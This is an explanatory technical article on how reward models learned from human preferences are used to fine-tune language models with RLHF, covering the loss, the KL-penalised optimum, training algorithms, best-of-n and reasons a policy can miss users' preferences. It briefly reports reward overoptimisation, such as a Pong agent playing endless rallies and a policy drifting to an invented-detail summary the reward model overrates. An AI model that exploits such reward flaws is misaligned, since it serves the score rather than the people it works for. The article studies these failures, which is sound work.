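# Reward models learned from human preferences: how they are used to fine-tune language models, and when the result fails to follow users' preferences

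## From human comparisons to a fine-tuned language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model using people's judgements of its responses. People compare responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to give any response a numerical score. Developers then use this score as the reward in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, which shifts the language model towards responses that score highly.

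Using a reward model saves human labour. Reinforcement learning can need judgments of millions of responses, while a team of labellers can supply some tens of thousands. The reward model judges the responses in their place by predicting what the labellers would have chosen.

### One post through the pipeline

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models at OpenAI to summarise Reddit posts. In one post, a nervous 20-year-old man asks for advice about his first ever date, which is the next day. He and the woman, whom he met at a festival, will cycle to the beach, but the weather is not good enough for swimming. The post is the prompt, and the response is a summary of fewer than 48 tokens (words or pieces of words).

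Developers start with a pretrained model, which has learned only to continue text. They train it further on examples of the task, here the summaries that Reddit users wrote for their own posts. This step is called supervised fine-tuning, and the resulting model can already do the task. Its summary of the beach post mentions a date, the beach and a girl the poster met a few days ago, but not that he has never been on a date before. The supervised model is the starting point for the policy, the model that reinforcement learning will change. The developers also keep an unchanged copy, the reference policy, to measure how far the policy has drifted from it.

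Next, to collect comparisons, the team sampled summaries of each post from several sources, including the supervised model, the current policy and the original poster. A labeller read the post with two summaries and picked the better one. The published dataset contains 64,832 of these comparisons.

To build the reward model, Stiennon and colleagues took the supervised model and added a final layer that outputs a single number. Write x for the post, y⁺ for the summary the labeller chose, y⁻ for the other one and r(x, y) for the score. Training minimises the average of

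−log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The loss is small when the chosen summary scores well above the other and large when the order is wrong. (The formula comes from the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons.)

The last step is reinforcement learning, which runs without human involvement. The policy generates a summary of a post, the reward model scores the whole summary, and an algorithm changes the policy's parameters to make high-scoring summaries more likely. After this training, a policy with 6.7 billion parameters wrote a summary of the beach post that included the first date, the cycling, the request for tips and the nerves. The team could then collect comparisons on the new policy's summaries and repeat the process.

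The gain was large for the time. Labellers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter policy to the original posters' summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size.

### Where the method came from

The method began with simulated robots and Atari games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, and asked which showed the better behaviour. The researchers used comparisons because people gave them more consistently than absolute scores. From 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, for which nobody had a ready reward formula.

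Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the method to text, using OpenAI's 774-million-parameter GPT-2. Labellers picked the best of four responses. About 5,000 such choices were enough to make the model continue a story in a cheerful or a vividly descriptive style. Summarization took 60,000 choices, and the result appeared successful because labellers preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles.

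Ziegler and colleagues found that the model mostly copied, lifting whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news. Copied sentences usually stay accurate. The researchers judged 29 of 30 copied news summaries accurate, against 19 of 30 from a supervised model that paraphrased. The instructions had told labellers to penalise inaccuracy and redundancy but had not mentioned copying. Accuracy does not explain, however, why labellers also preferred the first three sentences of a news article to a person's summary of it. The researchers suspected that labellers were mainly checking for copying because it is quick and let them get through more work. On the Reddit task, the researchers agreed with the labellers on the best of four summaries only 46% of the time, and with one another about 60% of the time, so the model had been fitted to labels that partly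 measured something other than summary quality.

That experience shaped the 2020 study. Stiennon and colleagues collected labels in large batches, which made quality checks easier. They also answered labellers' questions in a shared chat room and gave them regular feedback. Labellers then agreed with researchers 77% of the time when comparing pairs of summaries, about as often as researchers agreed with each other.

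In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) widened the task from summaries to almost any instruction. They hired 40 contractors and used about 13,000 prompts for supervised fine-tuning, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. Labellers preferred answers from the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues specified that they had aligned the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their own labellers and researchers. They also reported that InstructGPT still sometimes ignored instructions and made up facts.

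The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares InstructGPT's three steps with later, longer recipes. Tülu 3, a fully open recipe from 2024, uses about a million instruction examples, then about a million preference pairs, then reinforcement learning on some 10,000 prompts whose answers a program can check. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, gets most of its reinforcement learning from checkable problems, with reward models trained on preferences added in the last stage. The learned reward model is therefore now one of several training signals. It is still used where no program can check the answer, which includes most of what people mean by a helpful or well-written response.

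### The objective and its exact optimum

Left to maximise the score alone, a policy would end up giving one response to each prompt, the one with the highest score. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that this collapse would happen even with a flawless reward model, because the plain objective gives no credit for variety. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. Write π for the policy and π₀ for the reference policy. For each prompt x, training tries to maximise

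E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The first term is the average score of responses drawn from the policy. The second contains the KL divergence, which is the average of log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) over the same responses, measured in nats. A divergence of 10 nats means the policy's responses are, on a geometric average, about 22,000 times more probable under the policy than under the reference policy. The KL coefficient β sets how much each nat subtracts from the objective.

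According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of response and keeps its responses close to those on which the reward model was trained. In the story-continuation experiments of Ziegler and colleagues, labellers judged only style, so the experiments also relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

This objective has an exact solution. Call it q:

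q(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

The policy q that maximizes the objective gives each response its reference probability multiplied by exp(score/β), divided by the total Z(x) so that the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting the definition of q into the objective and rearranging gives β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ q). The first term does not depend on the policy π. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals q, so the objective is highest there.

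Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayesian updating, with the reference policy as the prior and the exponentiated score as the evidence. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) derives the same result and traces its form to older work on reinforcement learning.

To see how much β matters, suppose only three summaries of the beach post are possible. Summary A leaves out that this is a first date, B mentions it, and C adds the cycling and the nerves. The reference probabilities and scores are invented.

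| Summary | Reference probability | Score | Optimum at β = 1 | Optimum at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| B | 0.25 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| C | 0.05 | 3 | 0.42 | 0.89 |

At β = 1, the three products are 0.70 × 1 = 0.70, 0.25 × e ≈ 0.68 and 0.05 × e³ ≈ 1.00. Dividing each by their sum, about 2.38, gives the fourth column. At β = 0.5, the exponents double, and the product for C rises to 0.05 × e⁶ ≈ 20.2, compared with 0.70 for A and 1.85 for B.

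The average score rises from 0.40 under the reference policy to 1.55 at β = 1 and 2.74 at β = 0.5. The KL divergence rises from zero to 0.68 and 2.37 nats. A policy that always gave C would score 3 at a divergence of 3.00 nats. Doubling every score would have the same effect as halving β, so a value of β is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the reward model's scores. Ziegler and colleagues used β = 0.1 for news and 0.03 for Reddit posts. For the style tasks, they adjusted β during training to hold the divergence near a target of 6 nats for descriptive text and 10 for cheerful text.

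Since the score is in an exponent, a high enough score can outweigh a very low reference probability. Only a response with a reference probability of zero stays at zero whatever its score. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that language models rarely give any token a probability of exactly zero, although the probability of a whole response can be extremely small.

### How training approaches the optimum

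Nobody can compute q for a real language model, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, so training moves the policy toward q by sampling. The policy generates responses, and the reward model scores them. The algorithm then makes a response's tokens more likely if its reward is higher than expected and less likely if it is lower. A response's advantage is its reward minus the expected reward. The three algorithms in common use differ mainly in how they estimate the expected reward, and the account of them here follows the RLHF Book.

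Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which all three OpenAI studies used, trains an extra network, called a value model, to predict at each token the reward still to come. The value model is often as large as the policy itself. PPO also limits the size of each step. It usually makes one to four updates on the same batch of responses, and it tracks the ratio between each token's new probability and its probability when the batch was generated. Once that ratio has moved beyond a set margin in the direction indicated by the advantage, the token stops contributing to the update. The KL penalty is subtracted from the reward at each token.

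REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) does not use the value model. The policy generates several responses to the same prompt, and the expected level for each response is the average reward of the others. Ignoring the KL penalty, suppose the four samples for the beach post are A, A, B and C, with scores 0, 0, 1 and 3. C's advantage is 2.67, because the other three samples average 0.33. B's score equals the average of the other three, so its advantage is zero. Each A has an advantage of −1.33.

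Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced, also compares responses to one prompt. It subtracts the mean score of the whole group from each response's score, divides the result by the group's standard deviation and keeps PPO's limit on step size. Its standard form includes the KL penalty as a separate term in the loss. The same four samples get advantages of −0.82, −0.82, 0 and 1.63. Because of the division, scores of 0, 0, 0.1 and 0.3 would give exactly the same advantages under GRPO, while RLOO's advantages would shrink to a tenth. Under GRPO, a prompt on which the responses hardly differ can therefore change the policy as much as one on which they differ a great deal.

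The KL penalty has become less common. Many developers who adapted RLHF code to reasoning problems with checkable answers have switched it off. Without the penalty, the formula for q no longer describes the target of training, and developers have to limit how far the model moves from its starting point by taking small steps and stopping in time.

### Best-of-n

Developers can also use a reward model without changing the policy at all. In best-of-n sampling the reference policy generates n responses to a prompt and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. The method costs n times as much at every use, but it needs no reinforcement learning, and its KL divergence from the reference policy follows from n alone:

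log n − (n−1)/n

The formula follows from ranking responses by score, where a response's rank u is the share of the reference policy's responses that score lower. For a single random response, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A response with rank u is the best of n only if the other n − 1 score lower, which has probability uⁿ⁻¹. Any of the n responses could be the best, so selection multiplies the probability of a response by n·uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that factor over the selected responses, which is log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. For the highest of n random ranks, the average of log u is −1/n, so the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

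The result is 0.64 nats for n = 4, 1.84 for n = 16 and 3.62 for n = 100. Divergence grows only with the logarithm of n, so best-of-n stays close to the reference policy unless n is very large.

The derivation assumes that no two responses tie. With only three possible summaries, ties are frequent, so the true divergence is smaller than the derived value. In the beach example, best-of-4 returns A with probability 0.24, B with 0.57 and C with 0.19, and the divergence is 0.46 nats. At n = 16, the probability of C rises to 0.56.

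Some developers then fine-tune the policy on the responses that the reward model scored highest, a procedure called rejection sampling. Lambert describes it as widely used and poorly documented.

### Three premises

Three conditions must hold for the pipeline to produce a model that follows users' preferences. The comparisons must record what users want. The reward model must score the policy's outputs as the labellers would judge them under the same instructions. And training must produce a policy that meets the reward model's criteria. The three summaries of the beach post illustrate how each condition can fail while the other two hold.

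The comparisons themselves can fail to reflect users' preferences. Suppose that the labellers reward coverage and choose C, which mentions the cycling and the nerves, while people scrolling through Reddit would prefer the shorter B. The reward model predicts the labellers' choices perfectly, and the trained policy produces C. Internal checks would not reveal the problem, nor would more labels from the same people under the same instructions, so someone has to ask the readers. Even a careful project runs this risk. Stiennon and colleagues concede that any judgement of a summary involves an arbitrary decision about how to trade length against coverage. The copied sentences of 2019 are probably another example of this problem.

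Now suppose that labellers and readers agree that C is best, but that there is a fourth possible summary, D, which adds that the couple will go swimming. The post rules that out. In the comparisons, summaries with more detail usually won, and the detail was usually true, so the reward model has learned to give higher scores for detail. It gives D an 8. The reference policy produces D only once in a thousand samples, so rarely that the labellers never saw it. At β = 1, the optimal policy produces D 56% of the time. The error is in the reward model's score for a kind of response that was rare in its training data, not in the labels or the optimisation. Collecting new labels on the new policy's summaries would quickly reveal it.

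Christiano and colleagues saw this in the video game Pong. When they trained the reward model only on clips from the start of training, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so it played endless rallies. To prevent this, they kept collecting comparisons as the policy changed. If training continues against a faulty score, the score can keep rising while quality falls. Researchers call this overoptimisation.

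The third premise can fail even when the labels are good and the reward model is correct. With β set to 5 in the three-summary example, the optimum gives C only 8% of the time and A 64%, although the reward model ranks C first by a wide margin, because the penalty holds the policy near its starting point. Poor optimisation can have the same effect at a lower β. If C has a reference probability of 0.05, it is missing from 81% of groups of four samples. At one in a million, the training run might never generate it, so no update could reward it directly. Ziegler and colleagues measured such a shortfall in a test where they knew the reward function and could estimate the optimum by sampling. After two million training episodes, their policies still earned clearly less than the best possible reward at the same divergence, and longer training closed most of the gap. A failure of the third premise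 can be detected from the reward model's scores, because the policy's usual responses score lower than other responses.

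## What a reward model's score means

A reward model learns only from labellers' choices between responses, not from grades, so the meaning of its score depends on the statistical model that connects scores to choices.

### From choices to scores

Bradley and Terry published that model in 1952 as a way to rank items from paired comparisons. They gave each item a positive strength, s, and assumed that an item wins a comparison in proportion to its strength:

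P(1 preferred to 2) = s₁ / (s₁ + s₂)

A neural network can output any number, including a negative one, so developers write each strength as the exponential of a score, s = eʳ. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e to the power r₁ gives

P(1 preferred to 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

Suppose two responses to a prompt score 1.5 and 0.5. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is 0.73, so the model predicts that labellers will prefer the first response 73% of the time. The training loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labeller's choice. This is −log 0.73 = 0.31 if the labeller chose the first response, and −log 0.27 = 1.31 if they chose the second. A surprising choice also changes the scores more, because the size of the loss's slope with respect to the score difference equals the probability that the model gave to the response the labeller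 did not choose. Here the slope is 0.73 for the surprising choice, nearly three times the 0.27 for the expected one.

Over many labels, training stops changing the score difference when the predicted share of choices matches the actual share. The best-fitting difference is therefore the log-odds of the labellers' choices, which is 1 if they prefer a response 73% of the time, 2.2 if they prefer it 90% of the time, and 0 if they are evenly split. The difference measures how reliably people choose one response over the other, not how much better it is. For example, labellers might unanimously reject a summary because of one typo.

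Some labellers record how strongly they prefer a response. Anthropic's early labelling interface offered eight levels of preference, but the company reduced them to a binary choice for training, as Lambert notes. Meta added preference strength to the loss for Llama 2 and removed it for Llama 3, after the gains from including it had diminished.

### The undetermined offset

The loss depends only on differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt. The three summaries of the beach post had scores of 0, 1 and 3, but scores of 10, 11 and 13 would give the same predictions and the same loss. The added amount can also differ from prompt to prompt, and more comparisons between responses to the same prompt would never determine it. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, study the general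 problem that several reward functions can fit even infinite data equally well. They show that this ambiguity is harmless if all of those functions lead to the same result in the intended application.

The offset doesn't change which response best-of-n picks, because best-of-n only compares responses to one prompt. It also doesn't change the optimum of reinforcement learning. Adding c to every score for a prompt multiplies both exp(r/β) and Z(x) by exp(c/β), so the factor cancels. RLOO and GRPO remove the offset when they subtract an average over the group.

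The offset does matter when developers compare scores across prompts, for example to keep the best 30% of responses in a large dataset. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) tested this with six open reward models and 378 prompts. People had rated each prompt's four responses for helpfulness from 0 to 4. The responses with the top 30% of raw scores had an average rating between 3.20 and 3.33, depending on the model. Random selection would have given an average of 2.83, and selecting by the human ratings would have given 3.73.

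The researchers then subtracted from each score the average score of twelve other responses to the same prompt. This left the ranking of responses within each prompt unchanged but lowered the average rating of the selected responses by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The raw scores therefore contained useful information about which prompts had better responses, even though three of the six models had learned only from pairwise preferences. This is probably because one network scores every prompt, so a feature that raises the score on one prompt tends to raise it on others.

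The pairwise loss does not guarantee this benefit, but developers can train for it. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained two versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter model, one of which also learned to match each prompt's average human rating. The version without this extra target was slightly better at ranking responses within a prompt (it ordered 76.1% of pairs correctly, against 75.3%), but the responses it selected across prompts had an average rating 0.12 points lower.

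### Setting a threshold

A developer might want to show users only responses that score above 2. Even if scores were comparable, the developer would also need to know where on the scale responses become acceptable, and comparisons between responses do not contain that information. Lambert points out that the chosen response is only better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong.

Scores are also distributed differently for different prompts. *InfAlign* (2024) uses a reward model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness data to compare the scores of 100 responses to each of ten prompts with their ranks, and finds that the relationship varies by prompt. A fixed threshold could therefore admit a tenth of the responses to one prompt and half of those to another.

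*Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (Rho and Lee, 2025) gets the missing information by letting labellers reject every response. Rejection has a score of zero, so a response's score is the log-odds that labellers would choose it over rejection. A score of 1.1 means that they would accept the response three times for each time they rejected it. The standard for acceptance can vary by prompt, since people may tolerate small errors in a story but not in a factual answer.

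Even with a meaningful zero, taking the best of many samples can let through more bad responses. Rho and Lee tested this in a small experiment with film reviews, using a sentiment classifier with added noise in place of human labellers. Over 1,000 prompts, the reward model accepted 104 unacceptable responses with one sample and 210 with the best of 32, although average quality improved. On a hard prompt, where few samples are acceptable, each extra sample is another chance for a bad response to get a high score by mistake. Rho and Lee then generated the samples in two batches of 16 and raised the threshold with the number of samples. This reduced the number of unacceptable responses accepted to 63, with only a small loss of average quality.

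Anyone who sets a threshold therefore needs separate labels of what is acceptable, and has to check the threshold with the number of samples that the system will draw. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends a separate calibration step before using scores for safety decisions. Differences between scores are easier to interpret. *WildReward* (2026) reports that, after the differences for one reward model were rescaled, predicted confidence was within three percentage points of accuracy on average.

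### The assumptions and some hard cases

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one set of assumptions about labellers that produces the formula. Each response has a fixed value. A labeller perceives that value plus a personal error and chooses the response with the higher total. The errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, so the difference between two errors follows the logistic curve.

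Assuming normally distributed errors instead leads to an older model by Thurstone. The two models are hard to tell apart unless one response is much better than the other. If both predict that the better response will win 73% of the time at a certain gap in value, then at three times that gap Bradley–Terry predicts 95% and Thurstone's model 97%. At six times the gap, Bradley–Terry predicts that the worse response will win about once in 400 comparisons, and Thurstone's model about once in 9,000. The other assumptions can cause larger errors than the choice of distribution.

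A single score can represent a fixed trade-off, such as accuracy counting twice as much as warmth, but it cannot distinguish strong disagreement among users from indifference. Suppose labellers split evenly between a blunt, accurate answer and a warm, vague one, with strong feelings on both sides, and also split evenly between two clarifying questions that hardly differ. In both cases, the model gives the two responses equal scores. A label also does not record which quality decided the choice. The model has to infer this from patterns across many pairs, as *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) notes.

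**Independent noise.** Labellers prefer summary C of the beach post to summary B 88% of the time, which corresponds to a score difference of 2. A copy of C with a typo might beat B 86% of the time, a difference of 1.8. These two results imply that C should score 0.2 higher than the copy and beat it 55% of the time. But if labellers compared the two directly, perhaps 95% would choose the version without the typo. No set of scores fits all three results. The errors are not independent here, because a labeller who undervalues the cycling detail does so in both versions, and the error cancels when they compare the two.

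**Transitive choices.** Suppose a labeller chooses whichever summary is better on at least two of three qualities.

| Summary | Accuracy | Coverage | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | best | middle | worst |
| Q | worst | best | middle |
| R | middle | worst | best |

Suppose a labeller compares summaries P, Q and R in pairs, and prefers whichever is better on at least two of accuracy, coverage and brevity. Q beats P on coverage and brevity, P beats R on accuracy and coverage, and R beats Q on accuracy and brevity. The labeller applies the same rule every time, but any ranking of the three summaries gets at least one pair wrong. With equal numbers of each comparison, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three the same score and predicts a 50% chance of either summary being preferred in every pair. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the assumption of transitivity among the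 model's limitations because people's choices do not always obey it, but gives no data on how often they violate it.

### Noisy labels, too little data and the wrong model

When a reward model mispredicts a choice, the remedy depends on the cause. Labels are noisy when people give different answers on judging the same pair again. Random mistakes shrink score differences but keep their order. If labellers reverse one label in ten at random, the 88% preference for C over B becomes 80%, and the fitted difference falls from 2 to 1.4. The optimal policy then moves less, as it would with a larger β. Errors that labellers share are more serious. The labellers who favoured copied sentences in 2019 would have kept doing so however many labels OpenAI bought.

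Too little data is a separate problem. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modelling with Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks language models by users' votes. It had 1.7 million comparisons of 130 models, or more than 26,000 for each model on average. In a typical preference dataset, each response appears in only one comparison. This is too few to estimate a separate score for every response, so the reward model has to learn which features of a text predict a choice. When a feature has few examples, what the model learns about it depends partly on chance. In Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's experiments with 6,667 training pairs, retraining the same model with a different random seed reversed its ranking of the two responses in 15% to 19% of pairs. More comparisons should reduce this error.

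The typo and the three-way cycle are examples of errors caused by using the wrong kind of model. Labellers would give the same answers if asked again, but the errors would remain, even on the training pairs, however much data was collected. Fixing them requires a model that judges the two responses together.

### Accuracy on held-out pairs

To test a reward model, developers set aside some comparisons and count how often the model gives the higher score to the response the labeller preferred. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. They should set aside all the comparisons for a given prompt together, because pairs from the same prompt are closely related. InstructGPT's labellers ranked four to nine responses per prompt, which gives up to 36 pairs. According to Lambert, shuffling these pairs into the training data as if they were unrelated made the reward model overfit.

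Even a perfect reward model would not reach 100% accuracy, since labellers disagree. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If every pair were equally contentious, the majority share p would satisfy p² + (1 − p)² = 0.726, and a model that always predicted the majority's choice would match 84% of individual labels. If labellers all agreed on some pairs and split evenly on the rest, the same model would match only 73%. An accuracy of 75% could therefore be close to the best possible or well below it.

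Accuracy counts narrow and large wins equally, and it does not test comparisons across prompts. High accuracy also does not guarantee a good policy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a perfectly accurate reward model can do worse in reinforcement learning than a less accurate one.

### Disagreement with the training labels

Reward models often disagree with the labels they were trained on. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) examined an open 435-million-parameter reward model and 160,800 pairs of responses from Anthropic's dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness. An earlier version of the model, trained only on other data, scored the rejected response higher in 43% of the pairs. After training on these pairs, the model still did so in 26%. In 8% of the pairs, the earlier version had matched the label but the newly trained model did not.

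Wang, Zheng and colleagues had found almost the same share in the same dataset in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024). They trained ten reward models on it, each time with the data in a different random order, and averaged the differences between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses. For about 25% of the training pairs, the rejected response scored higher on average. For others, the average difference was close to zero. It was 0.0027 for two replies to a user who asked for help with an outdoor running routine, one asking what kind of running the user was interested in and the other asking what kind of program.

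Wang and colleagues then tested whether the disputed labels were wrong. They sorted the training pairs by average score difference and trained a new model on each tenth. Models trained on the lowest fifth of the data did worse than chance on a validation set, and reversing those labels improved the models. In the validation data, GPT-4 agreed with 95.6% of the original labels on the 500 pairs with the highest score differences, but with only 16.4% on the 500 with the lowest.

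This suggests that many labels are mistaken, but the evidence depends on GPT-4, which the researchers also used to clean the validation set. A language model may share the reward models' biases. Revel and colleagues found a similar pattern with GPT-4 Turbo. It rated the two responses as no different in helpfulness or harmlessness in 73% of all pairs. In the other pairs, its ratings matched 86% of the human labels where the reward model had been right both before and after training, but only 34% where the reward model had been wrong both times.

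A reward model with a disagreement rate of 26% may still be good, because people often disagree about which response is better. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowd workers only about 63% of the time. If the crowd workers agreed with one another at that rate, a perfect model would match between 63% and 75% of the labels. Developers usually train reward models for a single pass over the data to prevent overfitting, which gives the models little chance to memorise individual labels, including mistaken ones.

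### Scalar and generative reward models

Most of the models described so far are scalar reward models. A final layer added to the network computes the score from the network's internal representation of the last token. Scoring a response takes a single pass through the network and produces no text.

A generative reward model outputs its judgment as text. Developers prompt a language model with instructions for judging, the user's request and one or two responses. The model may generate an explanation before it outputs its choice of the better response, a tie or a rating. Developers can use an existing language model or train one specifically to judge. If the prompt contains two responses, they also have to check that swapping the order of the responses doesn't change the judgment.

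A generative model that compares two responses directly can represent the three-way cycle because its comparisons do not have to fit a single scale. But most reinforcement learning algorithms need a number for each response. Developers can count how often a response beats others to the same prompt, which puts the responses back on a single scale. They can also have the model rate each response on its own. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, for example, averaged ten sampled ratings from each of two closed models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5.

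A 3 on a scale from 0 to 4 may mean different things for different prompts, so a fixed scale may not supply the missing standard. In the *Poolwise* test of selection across prompts, the responses that the two Claude models rated highest had average human ratings of 3.23 and 3.26, within the range for the six scalar models. Lambert writes that generative models tend to trail scalar ones on reward-model benchmarks. The newer generative models in the *Poolwise* test did about as well as much smaller scalar ones, though this result comes from one dataset and a different task.

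## When the policy does not meet the reward model's criteria

Suppose that the comparisons record exactly what users want and that the reward model scores every response correctly. The trained policy can still produce responses with low scores, for four reasons:

- The KL penalty keeps some probability on low-scoring responses, even if training reaches the exact optimum.
- Training can stop before it reaches that optimum.
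- The objective rewards a high average score, so a rare bad response costs very little.
- Users write prompts unlike those in training.

Developers need to know why the policy falls short, because different causes need different fixes. Lowering the KL coefficient can help when the penalty is too strong, but not when the policy fails on unfamiliar prompts. In that case, adding similar prompts to the training set can help.

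### Low-scoring responses at the exact optimum

The optimal policy q gives each response its reference probability times exp(score/β), divided by a total. For two responses to the same prompt, the total cancels:

q(y₁|x) / q(y₂|x) = π₀(y₁|x) / π₀(y₂|x) · exp( (r₁ − r₂)/β )

The score difference is the log-odds of the labellers' choices, so if a share α of labellers prefer y₁, the last factor is the odds α/(1 − α) raised to the power 1/β.

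In the beach example, 88% of labellers prefer summary C to summary B, which gives odds of about 7.4 to 1, but the reference policy produces B five times as often as C. At β = 1, the optimal policy produces C only 1.5 times as often as B. At β = 0.1, the reference policy's odds of C over B are multiplied by nearly 500 million, so the optimal policy almost never produces B.

A small β is not always enough. The probability of a response is a product over all its tokens, so the reference policy can give one long response a far higher probability than another. If a poor response is e⁵⁰ times as likely as a good one under the reference policy, then at β = 0.1 the good one becomes more likely only if its score is more than 5 points higher, which means at least 99.3% of labellers prefer it.

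Developers can estimate the effect of the penalty without training a policy. They sample responses from the reference policy, weight each one by exp(score/β) and take the weighted average score. This approximates the optimal policy's average score under the penalty. If the trained policy already scores that high, only a smaller β or a better reference policy will raise its score further, not longer training. The estimate becomes unreliable at small β, when a handful of samples carry nearly all the weight.

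### Ranking accuracy

Training moves a policy toward the optimum gradually, and slowly on prompts whose responses all get similar scores. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) examined how close existing policies had come, using pairs of responses that people had already compared. It counted a pair as correct if the policy gave the preferred response at least as high a probability as the rejected one. The share of correct pairs is the policy's ranking accuracy. This measure depends on the probability of producing each response, whereas a reward model's accuracy depends on the scores it assigns.

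Most of the policies had a ranking accuracy below 60% on common preference datasets. Some had gone through RLHF and others through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on the comparisons themselves, without using a separate reward model or sampling new responses. In theory, both methods have the same optimum.

Chen and colleagues then used the ratio formula to calculate an idealised ranking accuracy, which a policy would have at the exact optimum. This requires the share of people who preferred each response, so they used AlpacaFarm, a dataset that records it. Since the result depends on β, they tried a range of values.

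| Policy | Ranking accuracy | Idealised accuracy (median over β) | Ranking accuracy, adjusted for length | Idealised accuracy, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B DPO | 42% | 99% | 54% | 98% |
| Tülu 2 7B DPO | 42% | 99% | 53% | 97% |
| Gemma 7B IT | 40% | 93% | 54% | 73% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 40% | 99% | 53% | 97% |

The penalty explains only a small part of the gap. At the largest β, Gemma's idealised accuracy falls to 67%, but its actual accuracy is still 27 points lower.

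The comparison is somewhat unfair to these policies, however, because the idealised figure is for a policy trained on the AlpacaFarm preferences, whereas each developer used its own data. A better test is whether a policy ranks its own training pairs correctly. Chen and colleagues trained three models with DPO on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. They report that when a 2.8-billion-parameter model reached its lowest validation loss, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference policy ranked wrongly.

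The DPO loss explains why. For one pair, it is

−log σ( β · [ log( π(y⁺|x) / π(y⁻|x) ) + c ] )

where c is log( π₀(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ), the amount by which the reference policy favours the rejected response. When the policy gives both responses the same probability, the first logarithm is zero and the loss is −log σ(βc). The ranking becomes correct only when the loss has fallen to that value. Every pair starts at 0.69. With β = 0.1, a pair with c = 10 has to reach 0.31, and a pair with c = 50 has to reach 0.007. Training can therefore reduce the average loss a great deal by widening the gap on pairs that are already correct.

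### Why ranking is not the same as sampling

A policy with poor ranking accuracy can still give good responses. Suppose it can phrase a good answer in 1,000 ways, each with a probability of 0.0009, and gives one short, poor answer with a probability of 0.1. Users get a good answer 90% of the time, yet every pair that compares a good answer with the poor one counts as wrong, because the poor answer is more likely than any single good one. Length also lowers ranking accuracy, because each extra token makes a response less likely and labellers often prefer longer responses. Adjusting for length therefore raises the accuracies in the table from about 41% to about 54%.

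Conversely, a policy might rank two responses in a dataset correctly while giving both a negligible probability, so that the ranking doesn't affect what users see. Chen and colleagues found that early in DPO training, ranking accuracy rose together with win rate, the share of comparisons in which a GPT-4 judge preferred the policy's responses to a baseline's. As the policy moved further from its starting point, ranking accuracy kept rising but win rate fell.

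Chen and colleagues do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. Their results are good evidence that DPO training ends far from its theoretical optimum on the pairs it uses, but weak evidence about how often a policy trained with reinforcement learning produces low-scoring responses, because the policy generates those responses itself rather than taking them from a dataset.

### Testing the optimum with the policy's own responses

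In *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed the reward model partway through training and measured how far the policy's responses followed. The new reward model gave higher scores for headers, bold text and list markers, while a control model left those scores unchanged. The question here is only whether the policy does what the reward model rewards, not whether readers benefit from more formatting.

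The theory behind the test describes two opposing forces. Let θ be how far the policy has shifted towards formatting, p the extra reward for each unit of formatting and η the speed of learning. The reward pushes with constant strength p, and the penalty pulls back with strength βθ, which grows as the policy moves:

dθ/dt = η(p − βθ), so θ(t) = (p/β) · (1 − e^(−ηβt))

At the start θ is close to zero, so the policy moves at speed ηp regardless of β. It stops at θ = p/β, where the forces balance. Halving β should therefore double both the final shift and the time constant, which measures how long the shift takes.

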